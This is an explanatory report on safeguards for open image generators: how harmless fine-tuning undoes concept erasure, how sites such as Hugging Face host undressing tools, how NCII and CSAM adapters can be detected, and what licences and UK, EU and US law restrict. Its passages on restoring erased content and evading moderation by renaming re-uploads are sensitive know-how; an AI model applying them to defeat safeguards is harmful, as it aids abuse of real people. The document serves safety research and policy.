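### Harmless training that undoes erasure

When users fine-tune a model by training it on a few pictures to add a style or a character, they can also restore what its developer erased.

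In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. They ran similar tests with everyday objects and with unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). The table shows how often, in percent, the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning.

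| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14 → 95 | 19 → 99 | 55 → 84 |
| SDD | 56 → 97 | 0 → 36 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69 | 0 → 100 | 32 → 88 |
| SHS | 8 → 89 | 40 → 100 | 40 → 85 |
| SalUn | 36 → 94 | 83 → 91 | 84 → 87 |
| MACE | 4 → 39 | 5 → 3 | 28 → 32 |
| UCE | 0 → 0 | 2 → 3 | 65 → 67 |

EraseDiff removed the objects almost completely, but harmless fine-tuning brought almost all of them back. UCE was the most durable, perhaps because it directly replaces the meaning of a word. This works well for a celebrity, whom the prompt has to name, but badly for unsafe content, which has no single name. With UCE, 65 percent of the pictures in the unsafe-content category were unsafe even before any fine-tuning, so the edit's durability is of little use there.

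A little fine-tuning can bring erased content back. When MACE was used to erase ten celebrities, the erasure began to fail after 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures. Sometimes erased content returned without the user asking for it. For example, a prompt for an aeroplane could produce a car, one of the objects the researchers had erased.

Erased content can also return when the fine-tuning pictures don't resemble it. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) reports that erased content came back in models fine-tuned on ten concepts in sequence, even when the training was general or unrelated.

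Li and colleagues found the same with nudity. They fine-tuned five erased models for 200 steps on each of two collections, DreamBench++ and 100 pictures from DiffusionDB. DreamBench++ contains no harmful images, according to its publisher. The DiffusionDB pictures came from ordinary users of Stable Diffusion, so some may have been mildly suggestive. The table shows what percentage of the fine-tuned models' images contained nudity when they were given I2P's 931 sexual prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any safeguard, the figure was 36 percent.

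| Model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| Pan and colleagues' method, better version | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn had held up well against adversarial prompts but lost most of its protection after 200 training steps on DiffusionDB, so withstanding such prompts evidently doesn't ensure that a safeguard will survive further training. ResAlign is Li and colleagues' own method.

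Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified, linear diffusion model. Every training step moves the weights in some direction. If that direction overlaps at all with the directions that represent the erased concept, the concept starts to return. In their analysis, the resulting change to the erased part of the weights is at least

2 × √(1 − a) × √g / [a × v + (1 − a)]

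where g is the overlap and a is the share of the clean picture that remains at a given noise level. The last quantity, v, measures how much the new training pictures vary along the erased directions.

With a small overlap of g = 0.01 and a nearly clean picture with a = 0.99, the change is at least 0.02 if the training pictures vary a lot along the erased directions (v = 1). If they barely vary (v = 0.01), it is at least 1.0, or 50 times as much. Harmless pictures contain almost no information about the erased concept, so they do little to constrain those weights, and a slight push can change them a lot. Real image generators aren't linear, so this example only illustrates how the effect could arise, and its numbers don't apply to them.

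Suriyakumar and colleagues also ask who is responsible when this happens. A developer may have erased a concept in good faith, and a user may have trained the model only on holiday photographs, yet together they have produced an unsafe model.

### Erasure that is meant to survive retraining

ResAlign tries to anticipate the fine-tuning. Ordinary erasure minimises how harmful the model is now, plus a penalty for damaging harmless pictures. ResAlign adds a third term:

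harm now + penalty for damage + b × (harm after fine-tuning − harm now)

The factor b sets how much the model's future safety counts. To estimate the harm after fine-tuning, the software repeatedly copies the model, trains the copy briefly and measures the result. It then calculates how to change the original weights so that the next copy will be safer. Each trial uses a random choice of pictures and training method, so the model doesn't become resistant to only one kind of fine-tuning.

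Varying the trial runs was essential. When they used a fixed set of pictures, 18 percent of the sexual prompts still produced nudity after fine-tuning on DreamBench++. Varying the pictures lowered this to 3 percent, and also varying the training method lowered it to 2 percent. The procedure takes about an hour on one data-centre processor and hardly affects harmless images, but requests for harmful images can produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures.

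Li and colleagues tested ResAlign with four popular ways of personalising a model, including LoRA, and at most 0.5 percent of the sexual prompts produced nudity afterwards. ResAlign also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, where the rate rose from 3 percent to between 4 and 6 percent after fine-tuning. It was less resistant to UnlearnDiffAtk, whose tailored prompts succeeded 34 percent of the time, more often than against AdvUnlearn.

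These tests mostly simulate a user who means no harm. A user who wants the erased content back will train on pictures of it, and earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found that as few as 20 training steps can largely restore it in ordinary erased models. When Li and colleagues mixed sexual images into the training data, most of the other methods became nearly as unsafe as the unprotected model once a fifth of the pictures were unsafe. ResAlign was safer at every proportion, but it also became less safe as the proportion rose. Li and colleagues doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because a determined user can teach the model the erased concept as if it were a new subject, and these models learn new subjects from very few pictures.

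Other researchers have tried to make erased concepts harder to relearn. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) ties the erased concept to related harmless ones, so that a model loses the harmless concepts if it starts to relearn the erased one. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that reverses leading erasure methods through further training, and a more resistant method that has the model memorise substitute content.

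Such defences tend to work best against the training their designers had in mind. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four methods meant to stop a model from learning a chosen subject. For image generators, they used artists' styles as the forbidden subject. They changed one condition at a time from those each method had prepared for, such as by using different pictures of the same style. Protection weakened substantially, and in some cases the treated model learned the style at least as quickly as an untreated one. They did not test ResAlign, whose trial runs are more varied, so how well it would resist the same changes is still unknown.

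## What can hosting sites and licences restrict?

A hosting site can remove a model and shut down a tool that runs on its servers, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. A licence can forbid abuse or require a filter, but the developer has to enforce it, and developers rarely know who is running their models. Both still matter because most people who use an abusive adapter or tool found it on a website rather than making it themselves.

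Hugging Face, one of the largest of these sites, had more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. A Space is a demo that anyone can publish and visitors use in their browser, often with the model running on Hugging Face's servers. Because visitors never handle the weights, a prompt filter or output checker would work on a Space if somebody installed one.

### The AI Forensics audit

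On 28 July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of these Spaces. The audit started with up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks. A language model then searched the source code of those that produce images or video for any kind of moderation. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, released by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3 percent of the audited Spaces checked their output, typically with the checker that came with Stable Diffusion, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

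Source code shows only the safeguards that a Space's author added. The model's weights may contain others, and if a Space forwards requests to an outside service, that service may filter them. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore also tested the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her. Seven complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

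Testing nine models with one request shows that users often don't need to know how to evade a filter, though it can't give a precise failure rate. Hassan's letter describes a test of nine Spaces, whereas the audit describes prompting the models that power them. This discrepancy probably makes little difference because so few Spaces add their own checks.

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces as decoys. These looked like ordinary editors and had no sexual branding, but they returned an error message to every user instead of an image. The researchers kept only what users submitted, and in one week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. They sorted these with a model that processes text and images, and checked a sample by hand.

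| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets in 95 percent of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. So few of these requests involved public figures that a blocklist of celebrities' names would have missed nearly all the requests.

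Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual content. But it could also be too high. The researchers removed duplicates but logged no accounts or addresses, so someone who reworded a request after each error message would count several times. People refused by other services may also have been more likely to come to these Spaces. The figure describes a week of submissions to a few decoys and doesn't measure the share of Hugging Face users who want such images.

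It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people, since some may have been AI-generated. The figure for minors relies on a model's classifications, and the published numbers differ slightly. The audit's percentages imply that 4.9 percent of all requests targeted a minor, while a later note from AI Forensics gives "up to 4.5%".

### What Hugging Face says it can do

Hugging Face's rules already forbid sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The company presented an updated content policy in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), three years before the audit, so the main gap is in enforcement.

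AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback. According to press reports cited in Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards for image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked the company to say by 20 August whether it had tried either measure, how many Spaces it had removed, and which safeguards were the responsibility of the site, the Space's author or the model's developer. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission and two national bodies.

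The company's technical objection has some merit, because no single filter would fit all 1.5 million Spaces. Unlike a service with a single image model, Hugging Face runs code written by each Space's author, and that code may accept text in an unusual form, load several models or send the request elsewhere.

However, a site can restrict Spaces without reading every prompt. It could require image-editing Spaces to include a checker, or test them itself and shut down those that fail. Hugging Face already works with the security firm Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and shows users the results before they download anything, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

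### Finding undressing tools automatically

A week after the audit, AI Forensics showed that a site could test its Spaces automatically. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a prototype that submits a picture of a person to a Space, then checks whether the output is sexual and whether it still shows that person. A nudity detector such as NudeNet can do the first check. The second is needed because nudity alone doesn't make a picture NCII.

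For the second question, a face-recognition model turns each face into a vector. Two pictures of the same person should give similar vectors, so the software compares the similarity with a threshold. The prototype treats a Space as capable of making NCII only if the face matches and the picture is sexual:

| Face matches the upload | Nudity detected | What the Space probably did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
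| Yes | Yes | Undressed the person | Flagged |
| Yes | No | Made an ordinary edit, or sexualised the person without nudity | Not flagged |
| No | Yes | Drew somebody else nude | Not flagged |
| No | No | Made an unrelated picture | Not flagged |

The nudity detector in the second row has a serious gap, because it misses images of women who are dressed but in sexual poses, which some users of the decoy Spaces wanted to make. The face comparison in the third row has another, because if a user names a celebrity and uploads no photograph, the software has no face to compare with the output. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding a celebrity-recognition model for such cases.

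The threshold for face similarity is also arbitrary. If it is too strict, a Space that slightly changes the face will pass even though friends would still recognise the person. If it is too loose, the software may flag a Space that replaced the person with a stranger.

Bouchaud and Faddoul also argue that Spaces can be moderated despite their variety. Of the 55 top-trending image-editing Spaces, 83 percent used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other software operate almost any app built with it. The prototype could therefore query most popular editors automatically, and it found several that could undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't give its error rates, so it is hard to say how much human review a full-scale version would need.

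The prototype tests what a Space can do, so Hugging Face can use it to find and close many of the tools that people use for abuse without inspecting every request. This doesn't refute the company's claim about filtering every prompt, which is a different problem. A Space's author could change the code after passing the test, so the site would have to repeat it from time to time.

### Auditing adapters without making illegal images

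The prototype tests whether a Space can make nude images by generating one. A site can't lawfully test for CSAM this way, because generating it is illegal in the United States and many other countries whatever the purpose. According to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), hosting sites normally moderate adapters by checking descriptions, tags, user reports and sample outputs. An uploader can avoid most of these checks by giving an abusive adapter an innocuous name and no sample images.

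*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit adapters without generating images. The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, call it Gaussian probing. It is based on the fact that an adapter changes how the denoising network responds to pure noise, even without a prompt.

The software adds the adapter to its base model and feeds in a grid of random noise. It runs the denoising steps and records the activity in a few of the network's internal layers. It then repeats this with new noise and averages the results:

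signature = (1 / mT) × sum of h over m noise grids and T denoising steps

Here h is the list of numbers recorded from a layer at one step. The decoder never turns the grid into pixels, so there is no image to see. A simple classifier trained on the signatures of adapters with known purposes then predicts the purpose of new ones.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, which was to train a classifier on the adapters' weights. On roughly a thousand Civitai adapters, this classifier and Gaussian probing both scored 0.92 at separating adult adapters from harmless ones, meaning that each method would rate a randomly chosen adult adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 92 percent of the time. But the adult adapters tended to make larger changes to the base model, and the weight-based classifier had partly learned to detect the size of those changes. When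 the researchers made all the changes equally large, its score fell to 0.83, while the score for Gaussian probing rose slightly to 0.94.

The researchers then tested adapters specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held these files, and the researchers neither possessed them nor trained any of their own. Gaussian probing identified every one:

| Base model | CSAM adapters, all identified | Highest plausible miss rate | Harmless adapters wrongly flagged |
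|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 19% | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 10% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 5% | 4.2% |

The third column is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the number of adapters. With only 18 examples, a method that misses one adapter in ten would still have a fair chance of a perfect score. MIT's press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, calls the method 100 percent accurate without making this uncertainty clear. Suriyakumar and colleagues are more careful and say their results don't establish near-perfect detection in practice.

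False alarms could be a bigger obstacle because, as with prompt filters, harmful cases are probably rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 new adapters were specialised for CSAM. If a method caught them all and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, only about one in eleven of its alarms would be correct. At the false-alarm rate for FLUX.1-dev, there would be about 4,200 false alarms. A moderator can't settle a doubtful case by generating a picture, so the site would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's history, or hold the file back until an authorised organisation had examined it.

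The FLUX.1-dev result might improve with more computation. For security and cost reasons, the researchers used only four noise grids for that model, compared with 512 for the other two models. The method also flagged about 2 percent of the adult FLUX.1-dev adapters, but some of these flags may have been correct. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that the creators of some of these adapters may have included CSAM in the training pictures.

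Gaussian probing is meant to detect adapters trained directly on illegal material. It isn't designed to catch harm that arises when a user combines two adapters that would each pass on their own. It also wouldn't identify an adapter as a tool for NCII if it had been trained only on ordinary photographs of a private person's face.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a method that takes less computation and doesn't run the image model. In each layer, an adapter adds a table of numbers to the model's weights. The method finds the direction in which this table changes the layer's output most, called the leading singular vector. It then joins the vectors from all layers into one long list.

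For example, suppose the added table has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). Its strongest effect has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5. Doubling every number doubles the strength but doesn't change the direction. An uploader therefore can't hide an adapter from this method just by making its changes larger or smaller, which did work against the weight-based classifier in the other study. The paper reports that, across different datasets and base models, the directions reveal what an adapter was trained to depict. The calculation needs no graphics processor, so a site could run it on every upload and reserve slower checks for suspicious files.

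### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a site with a large collection of image models and adapters, to stop hosting models designed to depict real people. Researchers at the University of Zurich later found that it had deleted at least 50,000 of them, as reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

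Civitai had given uploaders short notice. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord, downloaded models before they were deleted and uploaded them to Hugging Face. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there. That is up to a tenth of the known deletions, but it excludes private copies and any others that the reporter could not trace.

The uploaders gave the files generic names, so a moderator who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new location, so anyone who knew about the site could still find the models easily.

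Hugging Face could also have recognised exact copies by comparing new uploads with a list of file hashes from Civitai. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. The list would miss altered files, because even a tiny change to the contents produces a different hash, but methods that examine the weights could catch some of those.

The two sites' rules also differed. Hugging Face's policy forbade sexual content without consent but not models of real people as such, some of which have legitimate uses. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and somebody might want them for satire. Civitai's broader rule is easier to apply because a moderator only has to establish that a model depicts a real person, whereas Hugging Face's rule requires a judgement about how people will use the model.

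Some files clearly broke the narrower rule too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models with explicitly pornographic names, including one for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the previews. That model had been online for almost five months. When the reporters sent Hugging Face the links, it removed some of the models but left others, and it didn't ban the most active uploaders. Transformer soon found many more models from the same accounts.

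A company spokesperson asked people to report such content to Hugging Face. Civitai also relies on reports to find harmful models, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, even though it uses concept erasure to keep CSAM out of its own image generator. Reports usually arrive after a model is public, when people may already have copied it.

### What removal achieves

The effect of a removal depends on whether the site was distributing a file or running a tool. When a site closes a Space, visitors lose access immediately because they never had a copy of the model. The Space's author can republish it or move it elsewhere, but someone who only knows how to upload a photograph and press a button has to find another tool. The decoy experiment suggests that many people look for tools this easy to use.

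Deleting a file has a weaker effect because copies that people have already downloaded keep working and can be shared again. Hawkins and colleagues counted 14.9 million downloads of "Celebrity" models on Civitai, all from before the ban. After Runway deleted its copy of the base model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, other users uploaded a replacement that anyone could download.

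Removal still makes a file harder to find. Someone browsing a large site may come across an adapter by accident, see sample pictures and download it with one click. After the ban, the same person would have to know that an archive existed. This probably discourages casual users, but nobody has measured how many give up and how many go to the archive. The count of 5,000 re-uploads measures how many files survived in one place, but not how often people used them.

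Sites can restrict abusive adapters much more effectively if they act early. If a site identifies an abusive adapter before publishing it, there are no downloads from that site to undo, whereas after a month there may be hundreds. Civitai's notice period gave people a reason to copy everything quickly. Notice is reasonable for an artist who needs to move harmless work, but a site that has decided to remove abusive models could disable downloads at once and handle appeals afterwards.

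Coordination between sites would also help. After the payment companies pressured Civitai, the models moved to a site with looser rules. If the largest sites shared hashes and followed similar rules, archivists would have to use smaller hosts that fewer people know. A victim would be clearly better off if an adapter of her face disappeared from the sites her classmates or colleagues use, even if copies remained elsewhere.

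### Gated downloads

A developer can also restrict who can download a model. On Hugging Face, the publisher can gate a model, which requires users to log in, share their username and email address with the publisher and accept its terms before downloading the files. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one at a time.

Automatic approval requires little more than filling in a form, which someone can do with a throwaway email address. Manual approval gives the publisher more control but takes staff time, and a popular model can attract many requests. In either case, an approved user can share the files with people who never requested access. Black Forest Labs gates some of its models, which mainly gives the company a record of who accepted its licence.

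Manual approval may work well for a model that only a few specialists need, such as one built to test CSAM detectors. It is a poor fit for a general-purpose image generator because the developer usually wants as many people as possible to use it.

### What licences forbid and require

A licence sets the conditions for using or sharing a model, and some developers set almost none. FLUX.1-schnell and the first Qwen-Image model came out under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people may generate, so a user who makes illegal images with these models does not breach the licence.

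The original Stable Diffusion came with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which allows commercial use but forbids using the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, or defame or harass others, among other things. The licence doesn't name sexual images made without consent, though its rules on harassment and illegal use would cover many of them. Anyone who shares a modified version must pass on the same limits, so in principle they apply to every later variant.

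The licence does not require a filter. It reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but ordinary copies of Stable Diffusion contain no mechanism for doing so. Stability AI's later licence, which covers Stable Diffusion 3.5, refers users to a separate acceptable-use policy. Since July 2025, that policy has forbidden sexually explicit content in general, even when the user runs the model at home.

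Black Forest Labs goes further with FLUX.2 dev, whose non-commercial licence requires users to apply content filters or review the results by hand. The company supplies filters with the model and says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they comply.

| Licence and example | Limits on content | Filter required |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (FLUX.1-schnell) | None | No |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M (Stable Diffusion 1) | List of forbidden uses | No |
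| Stability AI Community License (Stable Diffusion 3.5) | Acceptable-use policy, which bans explicit sexual content | No |
| FLUX non-commercial licence (FLUX.2 dev) | Bans unlawful content | Yes, or manual review |

A filter requirement is easier to check than a ban on harmful uses. The developer can find out whether a public tool has a filter by reading the code or sending a test request, but it needs the image or a witness to prove that somebody made an abusive image. A Space that ran FLUX.2 dev with neither a filter nor manual review would break the licence even if nobody had yet misused it. Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face could look for such Spaces using AI Forensics' methods.

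### Who can enforce a licence

Normally only the party that granted the licence can enforce it. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude made with Stable Diffusion isn't a party to the agreement between the developer and the user, so she generally can't sue under it. She can report the breach and hope that the developer acts.

The developer could sue a user for copyright infringement or breach of contract. It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, which are produced by an automated training process. A contract claim requires that the user accepted the terms, and someone who got an unofficial copy may never have seen them. For either claim, the developer first has to identify the user, who may live in another country and have no money to pay damages.

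No developer appears to have sued a user for breaking the content limits of an open-weight image model. Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, which is cheaper than a lawsuit and targets parties it can identify. In October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway had published, and then withdrew the request. That dispute was about who had the right to release the model rather than misuse.

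Licences have more influence on companies that want to avoid legal trouble. In June 2024, Civitai temporarily stopped hosting models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it found the licence unclear, and Stability AI issued new terms the following month. A business that builds an app on FLUX.2 dev has a reason to keep the filter, since it could otherwise lose its licence and customers. A licence does almost nothing more to deter somebody making CSAM at home, who already risks prison.

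## What can the law restrict?

Many countries punish people who share sexual images of someone without consent, and lawmakers have recently started to restrict the tools too. In June 2026, it became a crime in England and Wales to supply a nudification tool, meaning software that makes fake nude images of real people. An EU ban on AI systems that make NCII or CSAM has applied since 2 December 2026. Neither law forbids publishing a general-purpose open-weight model, and it is still unsettled how much a developer must do before release to prevent misuse.

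### Making or sharing an image

AI-generated CSAM is illegal in the UK. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers computer-made pictures that look like photographs, so it is a crime to make, possess or share them. The law on fake intimate images of adults developed more slowly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create such an image without the person's consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and never shows it to anybody therefore commits a crime, although the police are unlikely to find out.

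Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, the main US federal law on NCII, a person who knowingly publishes a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent faces up to two years in prison. Publishing such an image of a minor carries up to three years. The Act doesn't punish making a fake image of an adult and keeping it private.

US law on CSAM covers making or possessing altered images of a real, identifiable child. Images of fictional children are harder to prosecute because the First Amendment protects some of them. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed one charge against a man accused of making obscene images of fictional children with Stable Diffusion. The judge ruled that the Constitution protected his private possession of the images at home. The judge let the charges for producing and distributing them proceed, and the government appealed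 the dismissal.

In the EU, criminal law comes mainly from the member states. A 2024 directive gives them until June 2027 to criminalise making a fake sexual image of a person and then publishing it, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They may also criminalise making such an image without publishing it, but the directive doesn't require this.

These laws can only be enforced if somebody discovers the image. US internet companies must report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* explains. An open-weight model running on someone's own computer sends no such reports.

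### Making, supplying or possessing a tool

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows police to act before anyone has made an image. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so an adapter qualifies.

The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would think the tool was for a prohibited use, so an uploader can't avoid the law by calling an undressing tool a research project. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a private person is harder to judge. Its purpose is fairly clear if its creator posts it in a forum for sexual deepfakes, but prosecutors will need other evidence if the creator calls it a portrait model and shows only harmless samples.

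A second offence in the Act concerns tools for making CSAM. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders adapt ordinary image models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found one web page with links to models depicting 128 named victims. Before this offence was created, the law banned the pictures but not the models.

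| | Tools for fake intimate images | Tools for CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting or supplying | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Not an offence | Offence |
| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Main defence | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | The accused didn't know or suspect what the tool was (not available to its maker) |
| In force | Since 29 June 2026 | Not by late August 2026 |

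The official text of Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the CSAM offence as "prospective" in August. Once it takes effect, police who find such an adapter on a computer won't have to prove that the computer's owner generated a picture with it. The offence of supplying nudification tools doesn't cover possession, so someone who downloads a nudification adapter commits that offence only by adapting it or passing it on. Using it to create an image of a real adult without consent is a separate crime.

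In October 2026, the Home Office published guidance for police on the nudification offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). According to the government's factsheet, the CSAM offence won't criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. A developer of a general-purpose model would also be difficult to prosecute under the nudification offence, because most people would not regard the model as a tool for making fake intimate images.

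Some US states have their own laws. Minnesota has banned apps that let users make explicit deepfakes, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026). Federal law has no comparable ban on supplying such tools.

### The EU ban and its test of reasonable safeguards

The EU ban also covers some tools that nobody designed for abuse. The ban is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal did not include it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, and Parliament proposed a similar ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

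The amended Act bans selling, releasing or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel rule covers systems that make CSAM. Both rules also apply to systems that alter existing pictures.

The ban applies to a provider, meaning the person or company that releases the system, in two situations. In the first, the system is intended to make such material. In the second, the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must be able to correct misuse that people observe or report.

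The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, limiting use, and letting people report abuse. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent generation of the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

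The law sets no maximum attack success rate. A regulator could consider a 5 percent rate a large improvement over an unprotected model but still doubt that it meets the requirement to "reliably prevent" abuse, because users can try repeatedly. Compliance may depend on how the provider measured the rate and whether better safeguards were available.

The ban on intimate images covers only realistic pictures that expose a person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity. It does not cover cartoons or pictures of fictional adults. It also does not cover many pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear, even if the person never agreed to them.

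### How the ban applies to open weights

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but the exemption doesn't cover banned practices. According to the recitals, the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it distributed the system, for example as an open-source release. A developer of open weights can't update copies on other people's computers, so a regulator would probably expect it to publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one.

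It is less clear whether a filter supplied with the weights counts as an adequate safeguard. Under the recitals, providers have to consider how users might get around it "without significant technical modification". Users can easily delete an optional checker from a local copy, so a regulator could decide that the model also needs safeguards built into its weights.

Training a new adapter is more likely to count as a significant modification. But once someone publishes the adapter, thousands of others can add it with a click. Courts will have to decide whether to judge the modification by the work of the person who trained the adapter or by the much smaller effort of the person who downloads it.

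The ban's scope is also uncertain, because it applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model is normally only one component of a system. A download with a ready-made interface is more clearly a system than a file of weights. An adapter file may not be a system at all, even if its only purpose is abuse. A hobbyist who gives one away may also not be placing it on the market, because the AI Act defines that in terms of commercial activity. The recitals were clearly written with some open-source releases in mind, but they don't settle these cases.

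The Commission's AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement between them. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities supervise most others, such as an independent developer's app built on somebody else's weights. The Commission also has authority over AI systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. If national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the office has four months to state whether it will.

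ComplexDiscovery (2026) notes that the ban carries the AI Act's highest tier of penalties. These are fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

### What hosting sites have to do

Under UK law, a site that stores a user's nudification tool does not commit the offence of supplying it if the site didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. This exemption works well for an adapter that somebody reports. It is less clear whether it protects a site that runs the tool on its own servers, because the exemption covers storing information but doesn't mention running it.

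Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required US platforms built around users' content to remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. The UK's new Act also introduces a 48-hour duty, with personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, as Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) explains.

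These deadlines help a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online. But the American duty applies only to the picture, so she can't use it to remove the adapter used to make the picture. Other people can keep making new pictures, and she has to report each one that isn't an identical copy.

The EU's Digital Services Act treats model-hosting sites much like other hosts. They don't have to monitor everything users upload, but they can become liable if they know about illegal content and fail to act quickly. The new ban didn't yet apply when France's High Commissioner for Children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission after AI Forensics' audit, so any immediate action would have had to rest on other laws, such as the Digital Services Act.

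The ban could strengthen a similar complaint now. In the audit, seven of nine models complied with a plain request to undress a woman, which is good evidence that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. The person who published each Space is the most obvious provider. Hugging Face supplies the servers for many Spaces, but it is unclear whether that makes the company a provider too.

Australia regulates model-hosting sites more directly. Its industry standards have included duties for "model distribution platforms" since December 2024. In November 2025, its eSafety Commissioner announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were misusing models on the site. The new terms required uploaders to reduce the risk of people using their models to make CSAM, and the company could be fined up to A$49.5 million if it failed to enforce them. Yet AI Forensics found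 few safeguards on the site eight months later, so new terms evidently don't guarantee that uploaders will add filters.

### Four cases under three legal systems

The table applies these laws to four common cases. "UK" refers mainly to England and Wales, and "US" to federal law.

| Case | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model released with filters | Legal if the safeguards are adequate, but removable filters may not be enough | Generally legal, because nobody made it for abuse | No specific ban, though victims may sue |
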